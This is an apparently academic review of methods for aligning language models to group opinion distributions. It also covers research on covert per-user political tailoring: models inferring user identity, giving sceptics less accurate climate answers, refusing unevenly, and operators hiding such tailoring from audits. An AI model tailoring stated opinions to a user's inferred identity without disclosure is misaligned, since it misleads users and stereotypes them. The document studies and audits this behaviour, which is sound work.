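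To test the effect of disagreement, the researchers trained reward models on preferences in which one side won 100, 75 or 55 percent of questions. The 75 percent reward model still gave the majority's side a higher reward on nearly every question. After training with it at the strongest pressure, the language model preferred that side on 93 percent of new questions, about the same as with unanimous preferences (92 percent). With a 55 percent majority, the figure was 70 percent. At the weakest pressure, all three results were between 47 and 58 percent, so how far the model collapses toward the majority's side depends on the developer's settings as well as on the raters.

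### Group Distributional Preference Optimization

Yao and colleagues propose Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which separates the choice of a view from the writing. The model first writes a short label for a view, such as "very bad", and then a reply that should express it:

P(y | x) = Σ_b P(b | x) P(y | b, x)

Here b is the view, called a "belief" in the paper. One part of the loss uses KL divergence to move the label probabilities towards the group's survey shares, and also trains the model to write out the view in words. The other part is DPO conditioned on the label. A reply that calls EU climate policy a failure is compared with other replies only when the label is "very bad", so preferences that belong to different views no longer conflict.

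The target shares came from GlobalOpinionQA and covered 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into many short dialogues and wrote a reply for each possible answer. The table gives the results for Pythia 2.8B. The first three columns of numbers are Jensen-Shannon distances between the model's label shares and the survey's, so lower is better. The last column is the percentage of GDPO replies that expressed the view in the label, according to GPT-4o. Ordinary fine-tuning means training on example replies in the survey's proportions.

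| Country | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO | Reply fits label, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 | 58% |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 | 57% |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 | 59% |

GDPO clearly matched the label shares best, and DPO matched them much less closely than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the distances measure only the labels, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified fewer than six in ten replies as expressing the labelled view. It may be too strict, since it gave its own prompted replies about the same score (55 percent for the US). Still, the distribution of views in the prose could be far from the survey. Testing this would require hiding the labels, sorting the replies by view and comparing those shares with the survey.

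Yao and colleagues also show a GDPO reply that calls the EU's climate policies a complete failure, a view held by 8 percent of the group, and take it as a sign of fair representation. One reply can't show that, because a well-matched model should express this view in about 8 of every 100 replies, and a model that expressed it in half of them could have produced the same example.

The test sets may also be easier than they look. Yao and colleagues count their training and test sets in dialogues rather than questions, so rewordings of the same question may appear in both. Their second experiment used Amazon reviews of 692 films, with star ratings in place of survey answers. GDPO again matched the distribution most closely and produced the reviews that best fitted their ratings. This result is useful evidence because customers wrote the training reviews.

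GDPO needs a separate model for each group, and its training replies must be labelled with the views they express, which most preference data lacks. Yao and colleagues suggest adding the labels automatically with a program that detects stances, but this would reintroduce the judge's errors.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

A collapsed default would matter less if users could still ask for another view. Dierking and colleagues tested this on CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The two answers to each question represent opposite ends of one of six cultural values. They trained one copy of each model towards each end, then told each copy which end to follow on new questions. They left all questions about work and family out of the training.

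Before training, Llama 3.1 followed instructions in both directions on 88 percent of questions. After it was fine-tuned on one side's answers, it did so on 0.9 percent, and the drop was about the same for work and family. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 also became harder to steer. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini stayed above 80 percent under the weakest pressure but fell below 25 percent under the strongest.

A model could fail this test because it can't identify which answer fits the instruction, or because it can but doesn't give that answer. Dierking and colleagues therefore asked the models only to identify the answer that matched a stated principle. Llama 3.1 could do this in both directions on 76 percent of questions before training and 11 percent afterwards. Further training on this matching task raised that score to 94 percent and its score for following instructions to 95 percent, while it still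 favored the trained side by default on 90 percent of questions. A developer could therefore give a model a strong default and still be able to steer it with instructions.

Lost recognition is a plausible but unproven explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the model may just have learned to handle prompts of one kind, because the matching task used almost the same wording as the steering test. Their smaller experiment on Pew questions fits the lost-recognition explanation less well. They trained models towards the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. On political questions, steerability (the ability to follow either group's view) fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Training on the matching task also helped here, raising steerability to 66 percent.

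Stronger reward pressure also reduced steerability less in written replies than the multiple-choice results suggest. When Dierking and colleagues scored written replies on the seven-point scale, the models trained with the weakest pressure were often the hardest to steer. Scores averaged 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000, compared with 6.28 before training. Steerability declined with the length of training rather than with the strength of the reward pressure.

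All these tests used explicit instructions rather than examples of a group's answers, so they don't directly show that one-sided training weakens few-shot steering. However, the Spectrum Tuning experiments found that ordinary post-training often weakens it.

### Stance-distribution matching

To counter default collapse, Dierking and colleagues add a target distribution to ordinary reward training. Training then maximises:

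E[r] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ q)

The first term is the average reward, and the second keeps the model π close to its starting point π_base. In the third, p is the share of the model's replies that take each stance, q is the share the developer wants for each stance, and a smaller η gives the target more weight. The developer chooses q separately from the reward, so q could come from a survey of a named group.

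If training could solve this perfectly for each prompt, the shares would be a compromise between the target and what reward training alone would produce:

p(s) ∝ p_reward(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, with α = β/(β + η)

Suppose reward training alone gives a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50. At α = 0.5, the result would be about 91/9. At the settings used in the experiments, β = 100 and η = 1, it would be about 51/49. The penalty changes only how often each stance appears, so among replies with the same stance, the model still favours those with the highest reward.

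The third term puts the model's shares first in the KL divergence, so it penalizes the model only lightly for missing minority opinions. Suh and colleagues chose the opposite order for survey data.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, works in four steps:

1. A judge model decides whether a question is relevant to the value with the target.
2. The model being trained writes eight replies to the question.
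3. A judge places each reply to a relevant question on a seven-point scale between the two sides.
4. Each reply on the scale earns the reward model's score plus ln q(s) − ln p(s), where p(s) is the stance's share of recent replies.

For example, a stance with a target of 25 percent and a current share of 5 percent gets a bonus of about 1.6. If its current share were 50 percent, the bonus would be a penalty of about 0.7. The judge also marks broken or off-topic replies, which receive a fixed penalty.

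Dierking and colleagues report two training runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the first, the reward favoured achievement over care for others, and the target was a split on whether to defer to authority. The model's preference for achievement rose from 43 to 97 percent, and its KL divergence from the authority target fell by a little over half, from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the reward favoured indulgence and the target concerned individualism. The divergence fell by a smaller share, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both values and the reward pushed those answers in one direction.

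These runs show that a model can optimize a reward on one value while spreading its answers on another. They are weak evidence that it can match a real population, because the researchers invented both target distributions and gave neutral replies no share. The same judge model scored replies in training and in the final evaluation, so the trained model may have learned some of that judge's scoring tendencies. The researchers don't report a comparable run without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. They also don't establish whether the method preserves steerability.

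Pooling the replies to many questions causes a bigger problem when the goal is to match a survey. Suppose a group divides 50/50 on each of 100 questions. A model that always took one side on 50 of them and the other side on the rest would match the pooled target, yet its total variation distance from the group would be 0.5 on every question. For the same reason, a pooled score could fail to reveal that a model gives different users different answers. Dierking and colleagues know that the pooled version is looser, but they argue that users care more about the mix of views across questions than across repeats of the same question. That may be true of a general assistant, but a model needs a target for each question to match a group's opinion distribution.

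### Training on a tree of possible answers

Jo trained a model on the frequencies of people's short free-text answers from *Family Feud*, so no judge was needed during training. The method arranges the answers in a tree with one token at each branch, then trains the model on the share of answers that follow each branch.

Suppose 50 of 100 people answer "umbrella", 30 "sun hat" and 20 "sunglasses", and the model splits these into "um" + "brella", "sun" + "hat" and "sun" + "glasses". The first token should be "um" half the time and "sun" half the time. After "sun", "hat" should follow 60 percent of the time and "glasses" 40 percent. Multiplying along a branch recovers the original share, such as 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for "sun hat". The loss adds up the cross-entropy at every branching point:

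loss = −Σ_t w_t Σ_prefix Σ_v P(v | prefix) log Q(v | prefix)

P is the human share for the next token v, Q is the model's probability for v, and the prefix is the part of the answer already written. The weight w_t is 1 except at the first token, where Jo tried 5, 10 and 20, because an error there affects everything that follows. Otherwise, the formula gives a branching point that few people reach the same weight as one that many reach. A perfect model would still have the lowest loss, but training an imperfect one this way may put too much emphasis on rare answers.

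Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on a tenth of 8,714 questions, then tested it by generating 100 answers per question, grouping those with similar embeddings and comparing the groups with the human answers. Training reduced the average total variation on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30 to 20 percent. These are small improvements, since about two-thirds of the model's probability would still have to move to match the human distribution. The score also depends on the grouping, which used a fairly loose similarity threshold.

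The same model did better on OpinionQA, where it had to match the public as a whole rather than named groups. Jo trained it on 70 percent of 1,506 questions. The mean Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on test questions afterwards. Using a single temperature for all questions, without fine-tuning, reduced the distance to 0.17, so much of the gain didn't require the model to learn about particular questions. Jo claims that fine-tuning beat temperature scaling, but this is true only of the single temperature. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, though this requires knowing the true answers in advance.

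In another experiment, Jo trained on one of eight topics at a time and tested on the others. The match improved for every pair of topics except one. The largest gains came when the model trained on COVID-19 or politics and was tested on trust in institutions, and when it trained on technology companies and was tested on the culture around technology. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely topics are related. But since almost any topic helped almost any other, part of the gain probably came from the model becoming less certain in general. A control that trained on shuffled answer shares could separate the two effects.

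### Side effects

Jo also tested abilities that the training didn't target. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse in nearly all of 15 randomly chosen subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and was less certain of its answers. Jo suggests that the training had disrupted how the model handles option letters. Training on *Family Feud* had the opposite effect, perhaps because its answers include everyday knowledge.

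However, the *Family Feud* model wrote worse stories and jokes. It cut off about one story in three and often gave the set-up of a joke without the punchline. Jo describes this as a loss of creative ability, but a simpler explanation is that the model had learned to stop early, since its training answers were only a few words long, each followed by a marker that ends the reply. Its jokes were more varied than before, when it had mostly told one kind. Training on equally short texts with a single correct answer could show whether matching a distribution contributed to the damage.

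This is a single-author workshop paper on a model with 1 billion parameters, far smaller than any leading chatbot. The findings about stories and jokes come from reading 100 replies to each prompt, without a scoring system or independent raters. They are a good reason to check for side effects, but they give little indication of how large those effects would be elsewhere.

The evidence from larger models is somewhat better. After Spectrum Tuning, for instance, models often ignored precise instructions. In Dierking and colleagues' stance-matching runs, models also answered less reliably with a letter when asked to. The probability they gave to the two valid letters fell from 0.97 to 0.82 in one run and from 0.89 to 0.57 in the other.

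That decline may have little to do with the target distribution. In the same study, reward training towards one side, with no target distribution, did more damage, and at the two strongest settings the judge rejected about a third of the written replies as malformed. The extra training on matching answers to principles restored steerability well but left one of the twelve models with only 21 percent valid replies. Any kind of narrow training seems able to cause these faults, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of matching a distribution.

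Researchers who only want to simulate a survey can mostly avoid the problem by training a separate copy of the model, or by using LoRA and removing the added matrices afterwards. A developer who wants an assistant to follow a distribution in ordinary conversation can't do this, because the assistant uses the same weights to write stories and follow instructions.

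## What separates group matching from hidden tailoring to a user

An assistant that follows an opinion distribution in ordinary conversation needs a rule for choosing which one. Group matching bases the choice on the request, while covert per-user tailoring (hidden tailoring for short) bases it on the user's presumed identity without telling the user.

### The missing condition

Suppose 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another support a policy, and the groups are equally large. One model supports the policy with a probability of 50 percent, whichever group the user belongs to. A second model draws each answer from the opinions of the user's own group. Over all users, it also supports the policy half the time, because 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50. Both models therefore match the opinion distribution of the whole population. But the second supports the policy in 70 percent of its replies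 to one group and 30 percent of its replies to the other, so the total variation distance between its answers to the two groups is 0.4.

Scoring each group separately can favor the wrong model. If a researcher compares the replies each group receives with that group's own opinions, the tailoring model gets a perfect score of 0, while the even-handed model gets 0.2.

What these scores leave out is who is asking. Let x be the question, g the group whose view the user requested (if any), and u whatever the model has picked up about the user. For any two users u and u′, the condition is:

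P(y | x, g, u) = P(y | x, g, u′)

The answer to a given question must not depend on who asks it. A model can meet this requirement and still be inaccurate, for example by giving every user the same crude stereotype of Republicans.

Group matching and tailoring look the same when people ask about their own group. They differ when a Republican asks for a Democrat's view, or when the user names no group. Some steering prompts, such as "I am a Democrat", make the two hard to tell apart. For a base model, this sentence introduces the speaker whose answers come next, but for a chatbot it describes the user. A chatbot that then moves towards Democrats' answers would get a good steering score, although nobody asked it for a Democrat's view. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates the two by using "steerability" for deliberate steering towards a perspective and "sycophancy" for a model's tendency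 to agree with its user.

The condition also has to cover refusals. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes a system's political behaviour as a policy π with three parts: whether it takes a position (e), which position it takes (s), and what it conveys in other ways, such as how it words a refusal (τ). The user makes no difference if, for every user u and topic t:

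π(e, s, τ | u, t) = π(e, s, τ | t)

Averages hide failures here too. On a 0-to-10 scale of views about abortion, a system that refuses everyone usually averages 5, because researchers tend to count refusals as neutral. A system that gives everyone a balanced answer also averages 5, and so can one that gives liberals pro-choice answers and conservatives pro-life ones.

Hidden tailoring adds four things to group matching: the assistant guesses the user's identity, models what that group or person thinks, presents the result as its own answer, and doesn't disclose that it has done so. Researchers have mostly studied these separately.

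### Guessing who the user is

By 2023, language models could infer personal details from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. The best model's first guesses were right about 85 percent of the time. When one commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Many guesses were still correct after software had removed personal details from the text.

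The eight attributes did not include political leaning, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. GPT-4o guessed whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their posts on subjects other than politics. Its F1 score, which would be 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing, was 0.80 for Reddit users and 0.69 for users of Debate.org, a debating site. Posts about religion revealed a person's party more often than posts about sport or music. With a single text, GPT-4o scored only 0.61 on Reddit.

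The Reddit figure probably overstates how well this would work on the general public. Lee and colleagues chose users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, so the test left out independents and people with little interest in politics.

People may reveal more to a chatbot than to a forum. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and 80.4 percent of its first guesses about demographic and socioeconomic attributes were right. Real users may disclose less than these synthetic conversations contain.

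In all three studies, the researchers told the model to make the guesses. The results show what models can do, but not that chatbots profile their users without being asked.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models make inferences even about users who have said nothing about themselves. When they asked six models to describe the likely sender of a survey question, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 highly partisan questions, 75 percent of the replies identified the answer Democrats prefer as the one this person wanted to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that such reports may not reflect what produces a model's answers, but a prompt that leaves out the user's identity still isn't necessarily neutral.

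Wrong guesses weaken tailoring. In the 70/30 example, if the model identifies the user's group correctly with probability a, the total variation between the replies to the two groups is:

0.4 × (2a − 1)

At 80 percent accuracy this is 0.24 instead of 0.4, and at 50 percent it is 0.

### How well a group predicts one person

The methods for matching groups also provide the second part of tailoring, a model of what the user's group thinks. But a group's opinions are a weak guide to one member's. The best guess from a group label is the group's most common answer, which is right only for the members who give that answer.

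In the Pew survey on American science, the best guess for a Democrat is "losing ground" (65 percent) and the best guess for a Republican is "about the same" (49 percent). If the two parties are the same size, these guesses are right 57 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for guessing "losing ground" for everyone. Knowing someone's party therefore adds only 8.5 points of accuracy. An assistant that gave each user their party's most common answer would offer 35 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans a view they don't hold. Such weak prediction limits what tailoring can achieve and makes it a form of stereotyping.

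In the 70/30 example, a system that samples from the full distribution of the user's group agrees with the user 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50 percent for the even-handed model and 70 percent for a system that always gives the group's majority view. A system designed to please users would therefore agree with them more often by discarding the disagreement within a group, which good group matching preserves. Its answers to the two groups would then not overlap at all (a total variation of 1).

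A person's past answers are more informative than a description of the person. Researchers have studied this at least since *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023) by Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, which Wu and Bodhwani class as personalisation rather than pluralism. In *Aplaud* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues predicted individuals' answers to questions from four Pew surveys and the General Social Survey. The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly. The column for one fine-tuned model gives the best result from five methods that train a single model for all users, and the last column gives the result for a model adjusted to each user. Both columns use Mistral 7B.

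| Survey | GPT-5, profile only | GPT-5, five past answers | One fine-tuned model for everyone | Aplaud+, adjusted to each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 53.9 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 68.8 |
| Trust in science | 61.7 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Family and relationships | 49.5 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 65.4 |
| Economic inequality | 45.7 | 52.1 | 47.1 | 49.9 |
| General Social Survey | 46.9 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 46.1 |

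Adding the five most relevant past answers to the prompt improved GPT-5's accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Someone who has voiced a few opinions in a chat may be easier to predict than someone who has revealed only a party or an age. However, the main results don't include a baseline that guesses the most common answer for everyone, so it's unclear how much the profile contributed.

Aplaud first trains a LoRA update on everyone's answers and splits it into three matrices, U, Σ and V. It then keeps U and V fixed and learns a small correction C_u for each user:

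W_u = W_0 + s U(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ + α_u β_uᵀ

W_0 is the original weight matrix and s is a scaling factor. U and V hold directions useful for predicting survey answers in general, and C_u changes how much each direction counts for one person. The last term, made from two short lists of numbers, captures habits that the shared directions miss. Aplaud+ compresses C_u further. Tailoring the model to one person by training on their 20 to 40 answers takes a minute or two on a single processor.

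On the General Social Survey, however, the personalised model was 10 points less accurate than the best shared one. Li and colleagues built Aplaud to predict survey answers and didn't test whether it changes the opinions an assistant gives its users.

### Giving different users different opinions

Models change their stated opinions to suit the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) traces research on this behaviour back to Perez and colleagues, who identified it in 2023, and Sharma and colleagues, who found in 2024 that assistants adapt free-form answers to users' stated views. More recent studies have measured the effect of a user's identity separately.

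Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence to 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They used the Wasserstein distance to compare six models' answers with those of each party. Adding the sentence reduced the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. A sentence that identified the user as a progressive Democrat raised the share to 85–93 percent, while one that introduced a university researcher barely changed it.

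The prompt was a request for the model's own view, so this looks like tailoring rather than group matching. But the sentence resembles a persona prompt, and a model could misread it as a request for a conservative answer.

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The imbalance looks smaller when measured by share of questions, with shifts of 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 points to the left. The models already leaned left, so they had less room to move further that way, and those with the strongest left lean shifted the most to the right.

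Fu and colleagues tested the effects of a user's identity and opinions separately. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items and gave them a description of the user's political group, a personal statement with no group attached, both, or neither. Judge models then rated the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The group description alone moved all 13 models' replies towards the group's side. The gap between replies to right-leaning and left-leaning users ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5.

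The models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to stated opinions. Kimi K2.5 even moved away from the opinions users expressed. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed the model's strong response to identity.

The clearest evidence of stereotyping comes from users whose opinion didn't fit their group. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, replies from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about 7 points to the right, following the view expected of the group over the one the user had just expressed. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of such shifts, because the judges agreed less when a prompt contained both identity and opinion.

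The set-up also made tailoring likely. The system prompt included a request for an analysis "for a user whose background is provided below" and a description of the group's politics, so the models had less to infer than they would from a label alone.

Timoneda came closer to ordinary use by having scripted users reveal their views over several messages. The experiment covered 7,500 conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. After discussing abortion, the user asked whether it should be legal. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Gemma 4 refused to take a position with any user.

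A model that refuses to answer at the end of a conversation may still have tailored its earlier replies to the user. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but its earlier replies had leaned towards the user's views. When users summed up their views, its replies averaged 6.91 for strongly liberal users and 2.92 for strongly conservative ones.

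These users had stated an opinion on abortion, so a system could agree with them without knowing anything about their group. Timoneda then tested whether the effect carried over to a new subject by having users ask about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned. Of the six systems, only Grok gave answers on gun control that followed the user's position on abortion. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to hidden tailoring by group, because the system has to infer a wider political identity from one opinion and apply it to another question. Explicit labels, by contrast, changed the answers of every model that Fu and colleagues tested.

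### Silence

None of these studies tested whether a system would tell users that it had adapted its opinion to them. Fu and colleagues instructed their models not to mention the user's identity, so the lack of any mention in the replies doesn't show what the models would have done without that instruction.

They did find that tailoring to a user's identity is less visible than tailoring to a stated opinion. Judges said 18 percent of replies treated one position as the only defensible one when the model knew nothing about the user. This rose to 30 percent when the model had a description of the user's group and 38 percent when the user had stated an opinion. Many replies therefore moved towards the views of the user's group and still looked balanced.

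A user can't see the difference from a single conversation. As Timoneda points out, someone who receives a refusal can't know that another person received an answer.

Hidden tailoring can arise even if the developer never planned it. Training on people's ratings can teach a model to agree with users, because raters tend to prefer agreeable replies.

### Whether adapting to a user is wrong

Much adaptation is harmless, and an assistant that ignored its users completely would be a bad one. The condition forbids less than it may seem to, as an example about a carbon tax shows:

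| What changes with the user | Example | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | A teenager gets a simpler explanation than an economist | Yes |
| Relevance | A farmer gets examples about fuel and fertiliser | Yes, if the conclusion and the main facts stay the same |
| Circumstances | A farmer asks what the tax would cost their own farm | Yes, because the farm is part of the question |
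| Requested perspective | A farmer asks how an environmental campaigner sees the tax | Yes, if a campaigner who asks gets the same range of answers |
| Stated opinion | The farmer hears that the tax is a bad idea, and the campaigner hears that it is a good one | No |

A model may also change its answer in response to an argument. If the farmer presents new evidence about the tax, the model can take it into account, as long as the same evidence from the campaigner would have the same effect.

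Defenders of adaptation can go further and argue that opinions may change too. People adjust what they say to suit their listeners, which linguists call audience design. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inferences about users as central to personalisation and notes that records of users' past behaviour improve models' outputs. Agreement also seems harmless on trivial matters such as pineapple on pizza, where all six systems in Timoneda's experiment moved towards the user's opinion.

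Giving everyone the same answer can also be unfair. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of 1,540 Pew questions. A Republican could reasonably object to receiving the same Democratic-leaning answers as everyone else. But this is a better argument for changing the default or presenting several views than for giving each party its own answer, because tailoring would remove the lean only for Republicans.

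The case against tailoring is strongest on factual questions. Grok 4.3's answers about climate change averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 for strongly sceptical users. Those users received worse information because of what they already believed. Four other systems gave sceptics almost the same answers as everyone else, so accuracy on this subject doesn't have to depend on the user.

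Hidden tailoring is open to objection even on contested questions, where no answer is simply correct. Fu and colleagues worry that users may end up in an echo chamber without realising it. In the 70/30 example, an assistant that always gives the majority view of the user's group would never give anyone in that group the minority view. Users may also treat the assistant's agreement as independent support for their opinion, when the model has only returned its prediction of that opinion. Timoneda adds that giving different people different answers may look like manipulation once they notice.

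Disclosure would answer part of this objection. Someone who knowingly chooses an assistant that matches their politics can discount its agreement. But disclosure doesn't make a false statement about the climate acceptable, and it doesn't help a user whom the system has put in the wrong group unless they can correct the mistake. It also leaves a privacy problem, because a system can infer things people never meant to reveal.

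Researchers don't agree on where acceptable adaptation ends. *Poli-Bias* (2026) counts any shift towards the user's country as sycophancy if the facts and the task stay the same. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reserves the term for a model that "excessively" mirrors a user's perspective, which implies that some mirroring is acceptable. It measures mirroring by asking participants how closely explanations of ten political topics match their own views. A close match could also mean that the model gives everyone the same explanation and this user happens to agree with it.

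Relevance is the hardest case, because a model choosing examples for a farmer can end up leaving out the arguments for the tax. In the study by Fu and colleagues, judges found that 9 percent of replies omitted one side's facts or arguments when the model knew nothing about the user, compared with 20 percent when it had a description of the user's group. Such omissions can lead two users to opposite conclusions even when the replies contain no false statements or explicit opinions.

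## How easily each method could be repurposed, and what would reveal it

An operator who wanted to turn group matching into hidden tailoring would have to choose which group the model matches based on a guess about the user. No published experiment compares the methods for this purpose, so most of the table is inferred from how each method works. Only the accuracy column is based on measurements, which come mostly from survey questions rather than conversations.

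| Method | Data needed | Access to weights | Switching group for each user | Likely accuracy | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | A group label | No | Almost free | Uneven, prone to stereotypes | The label, in prompt logs |
| Few-shot steering | Survey results for every group | No | Cheap: a search and a longer prompt | Often better than a label alone | Stored results, retrieval records, prompt logs |
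| Fine-tuning on many groups | Thousands of questions with each group's shares | Yes, or a developer's training service | Almost free after training | Best on survey questions | Training data, and the label in prompt logs |
| Training on one fixed population | That population's shares | Yes, or a developer's training service | Not possible with one model | Good for that population only | Training data |
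| Separate community models | Texts from each community | For the community models only | Cheap once the models exist | Weak on answer shares | Routing records, and the models themselves |

### What each method would take

Persona prompting is the easiest method to misuse. Anyone who controls the instructions sent with a user's message, including a company that builds its product on another developer's model, can add a line that names a group. That line is also the clearest evidence of misuse, because an investigator who obtains the prompt logs can read which group the system assigned to which user. Users can't see those logs. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude chatbot, as it explains in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), but a published text wouldn't include a line added for one person.

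Few-shot steering also requires a store of each group's answers and software that finds the ones closest to the question. Public polls supply answers for large groups, but often not for small ones. The store would be hard to explain, because a general assistant has little reason to look up how Republicans answered a poll when the user hasn't mentioned Republicans. The retrieval records would show these lookups.

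Fine-tuning on many groups takes more work at the start, since SubPOP needed about 70,000 examples. After that, selecting a group with a label is as easy as using a persona line, and the label appears in the same logs. An operator could avoid this trace by training a model to respond directly to clues about the user, without a label. Only the training data and the model's behaviour would then reveal the repurposing.

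A model trained to match one fixed population, such as the national split on each question, has no such switch because its training contains no groups to choose between. It may still know about groups from earlier training, so a persona line could shift its answers. An operator could also train a small LoRA add-on for each group and load a different one for each user, which would restore the switch and leave a record of which add-on the system loaded.

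When each community has its own model, choosing a group is an explicit step. A system such as Modular Pluralism can pick the model that suits the perspective a user requests, but it could be repurposed for tailoring by picking the model based on the user's profile instead. An investigator could detect this by checking whether the chosen model still varied with the user in routing records for requests that named no perspective.

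Prediction-powered inference offers little to repurpose, because it corrects a survey estimate and leaves the model's replies alone.

### What training would add to a capable assistant

Assistants can already tailor their replies to a user's politics without any of this training. Describing the user's political group shifted the replies of all 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested. *Framing the Narrative* found, across ten models, ten topics and three countries, that political terms and loaded premises also shifted a model's stance, even when the user did not state an ideology. Restricting survey fine-tuning would therefore do little to prevent hidden tailoring.

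A developer could loosen or remove an assistant's political restraint with ordinary training, and would not need survey data to do it either. In Timoneda's experiment, five of six systems refused between 76 and 100 percent of direct questions about abortion, but all six followed the user's taste on pineapple pizza. Timoneda takes this as evidence that the restraint is a policy and that the systems can already adapt to users.

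Survey data would add realistic disagreement within each group, and a closer match to the real splits makes the tailoring harder to detect. In the example of two groups that split 70/30 and 30/70 on a policy, a crude system that always gives each group's majority view would be detectable after about four conversations per group. Detecting a system that reproduced the real splits would take about 21 per group, because many users would receive their group's minority view.

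Users might also like the result better. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred replies from models fine-tuned on users' preferences to replies personalised through the prompt. That finding is about replies in general and doesn't show that people want political agreement.

However, the random-country test by Cao and colleagues showed that much of what a model learns from group data is how people in general answer surveys. That is of little use for tailoring to a particular group, so the benefit of group data is easy to overstate.

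### Asking the same question as different users

Outsiders rarely have access to logs or training data, so they have to look for tailoring in the replies. In a paired-identity audit, simulated users ask an assistant the same question and differ only in what they reveal about themselves. Timoneda's design comes from correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers nearly identical job applications under different names.

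One reply per user proves nothing, because a model can answer the same person differently each time. If a system supports a policy in a share p of its replies to one identity and q of its replies to another, the number of conversations needed for each identity is roughly:

n ≈ 7.8 × [p(1−p) + q(1−q)] / (p − q)²

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two identities, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a test needs about 21 conversations per identity if the rates of a given answer are 70 and 30 percent, and about 390 if they are 55 and 45 percent. Timoneda ran 50 per identity. With one yes-or-no answer from each conversation, that would reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more, although a finer scale and repeated questions help detect smaller ones.

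Chance can also make a system appear to tailor its replies. Two batches of replies will nearly always differ a little, and because total variation can't be negative, these differences don't average out to zero. If a system supports the policy half the time whoever asks, the total variation between two batches of 50 replies will be about 0.08 on average. Auditors can measure this noise by running the same identity twice, and only a larger difference between identities counts as evidence of tailoring.

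Judges should score the position, the tone and any refusal separately, so that tone isn't mistaken for stance, and where possible they should not know who asked. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, although both were among the systems under test. The two models agreed on 93.9 percent of classifications, and the main results held with either judge alone. A human coder's scores were within one point of theirs 78 percent of the time, which is close enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

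Refusals also leave few answers to score. Only 65 of Claude's answers about abortion in the main analysis took a position. Timoneda found that these moved slightly towards the user's side, but the result didn't hold after accounting for the possibility that Claude was selective about which users it answered. There is much stronger evidence that Claude answered strongly conservative users more often than others.

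An audit should also include requests for a named group's view. For example, a simulated Republican and a simulated Democrat would both ask how Democrats see a carbon tax. Any difference beyond noise between the answers they receive is a sign of tailoring to the user. None of the published audits described here reports this comparison.

Tests need to convey the user's identity in more than one way. A label such as "conservative" shows how a system responds when told who the user is, but most users reveal their identity through their opinions, location or language. Timoneda cites a 2025 audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 percent of those asked in English. Tests also need to include long conversations. Timoneda reports that Nogueira and colleagues (2026) found two to three times as much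 sycophancy after sustained argument as after a direct question.

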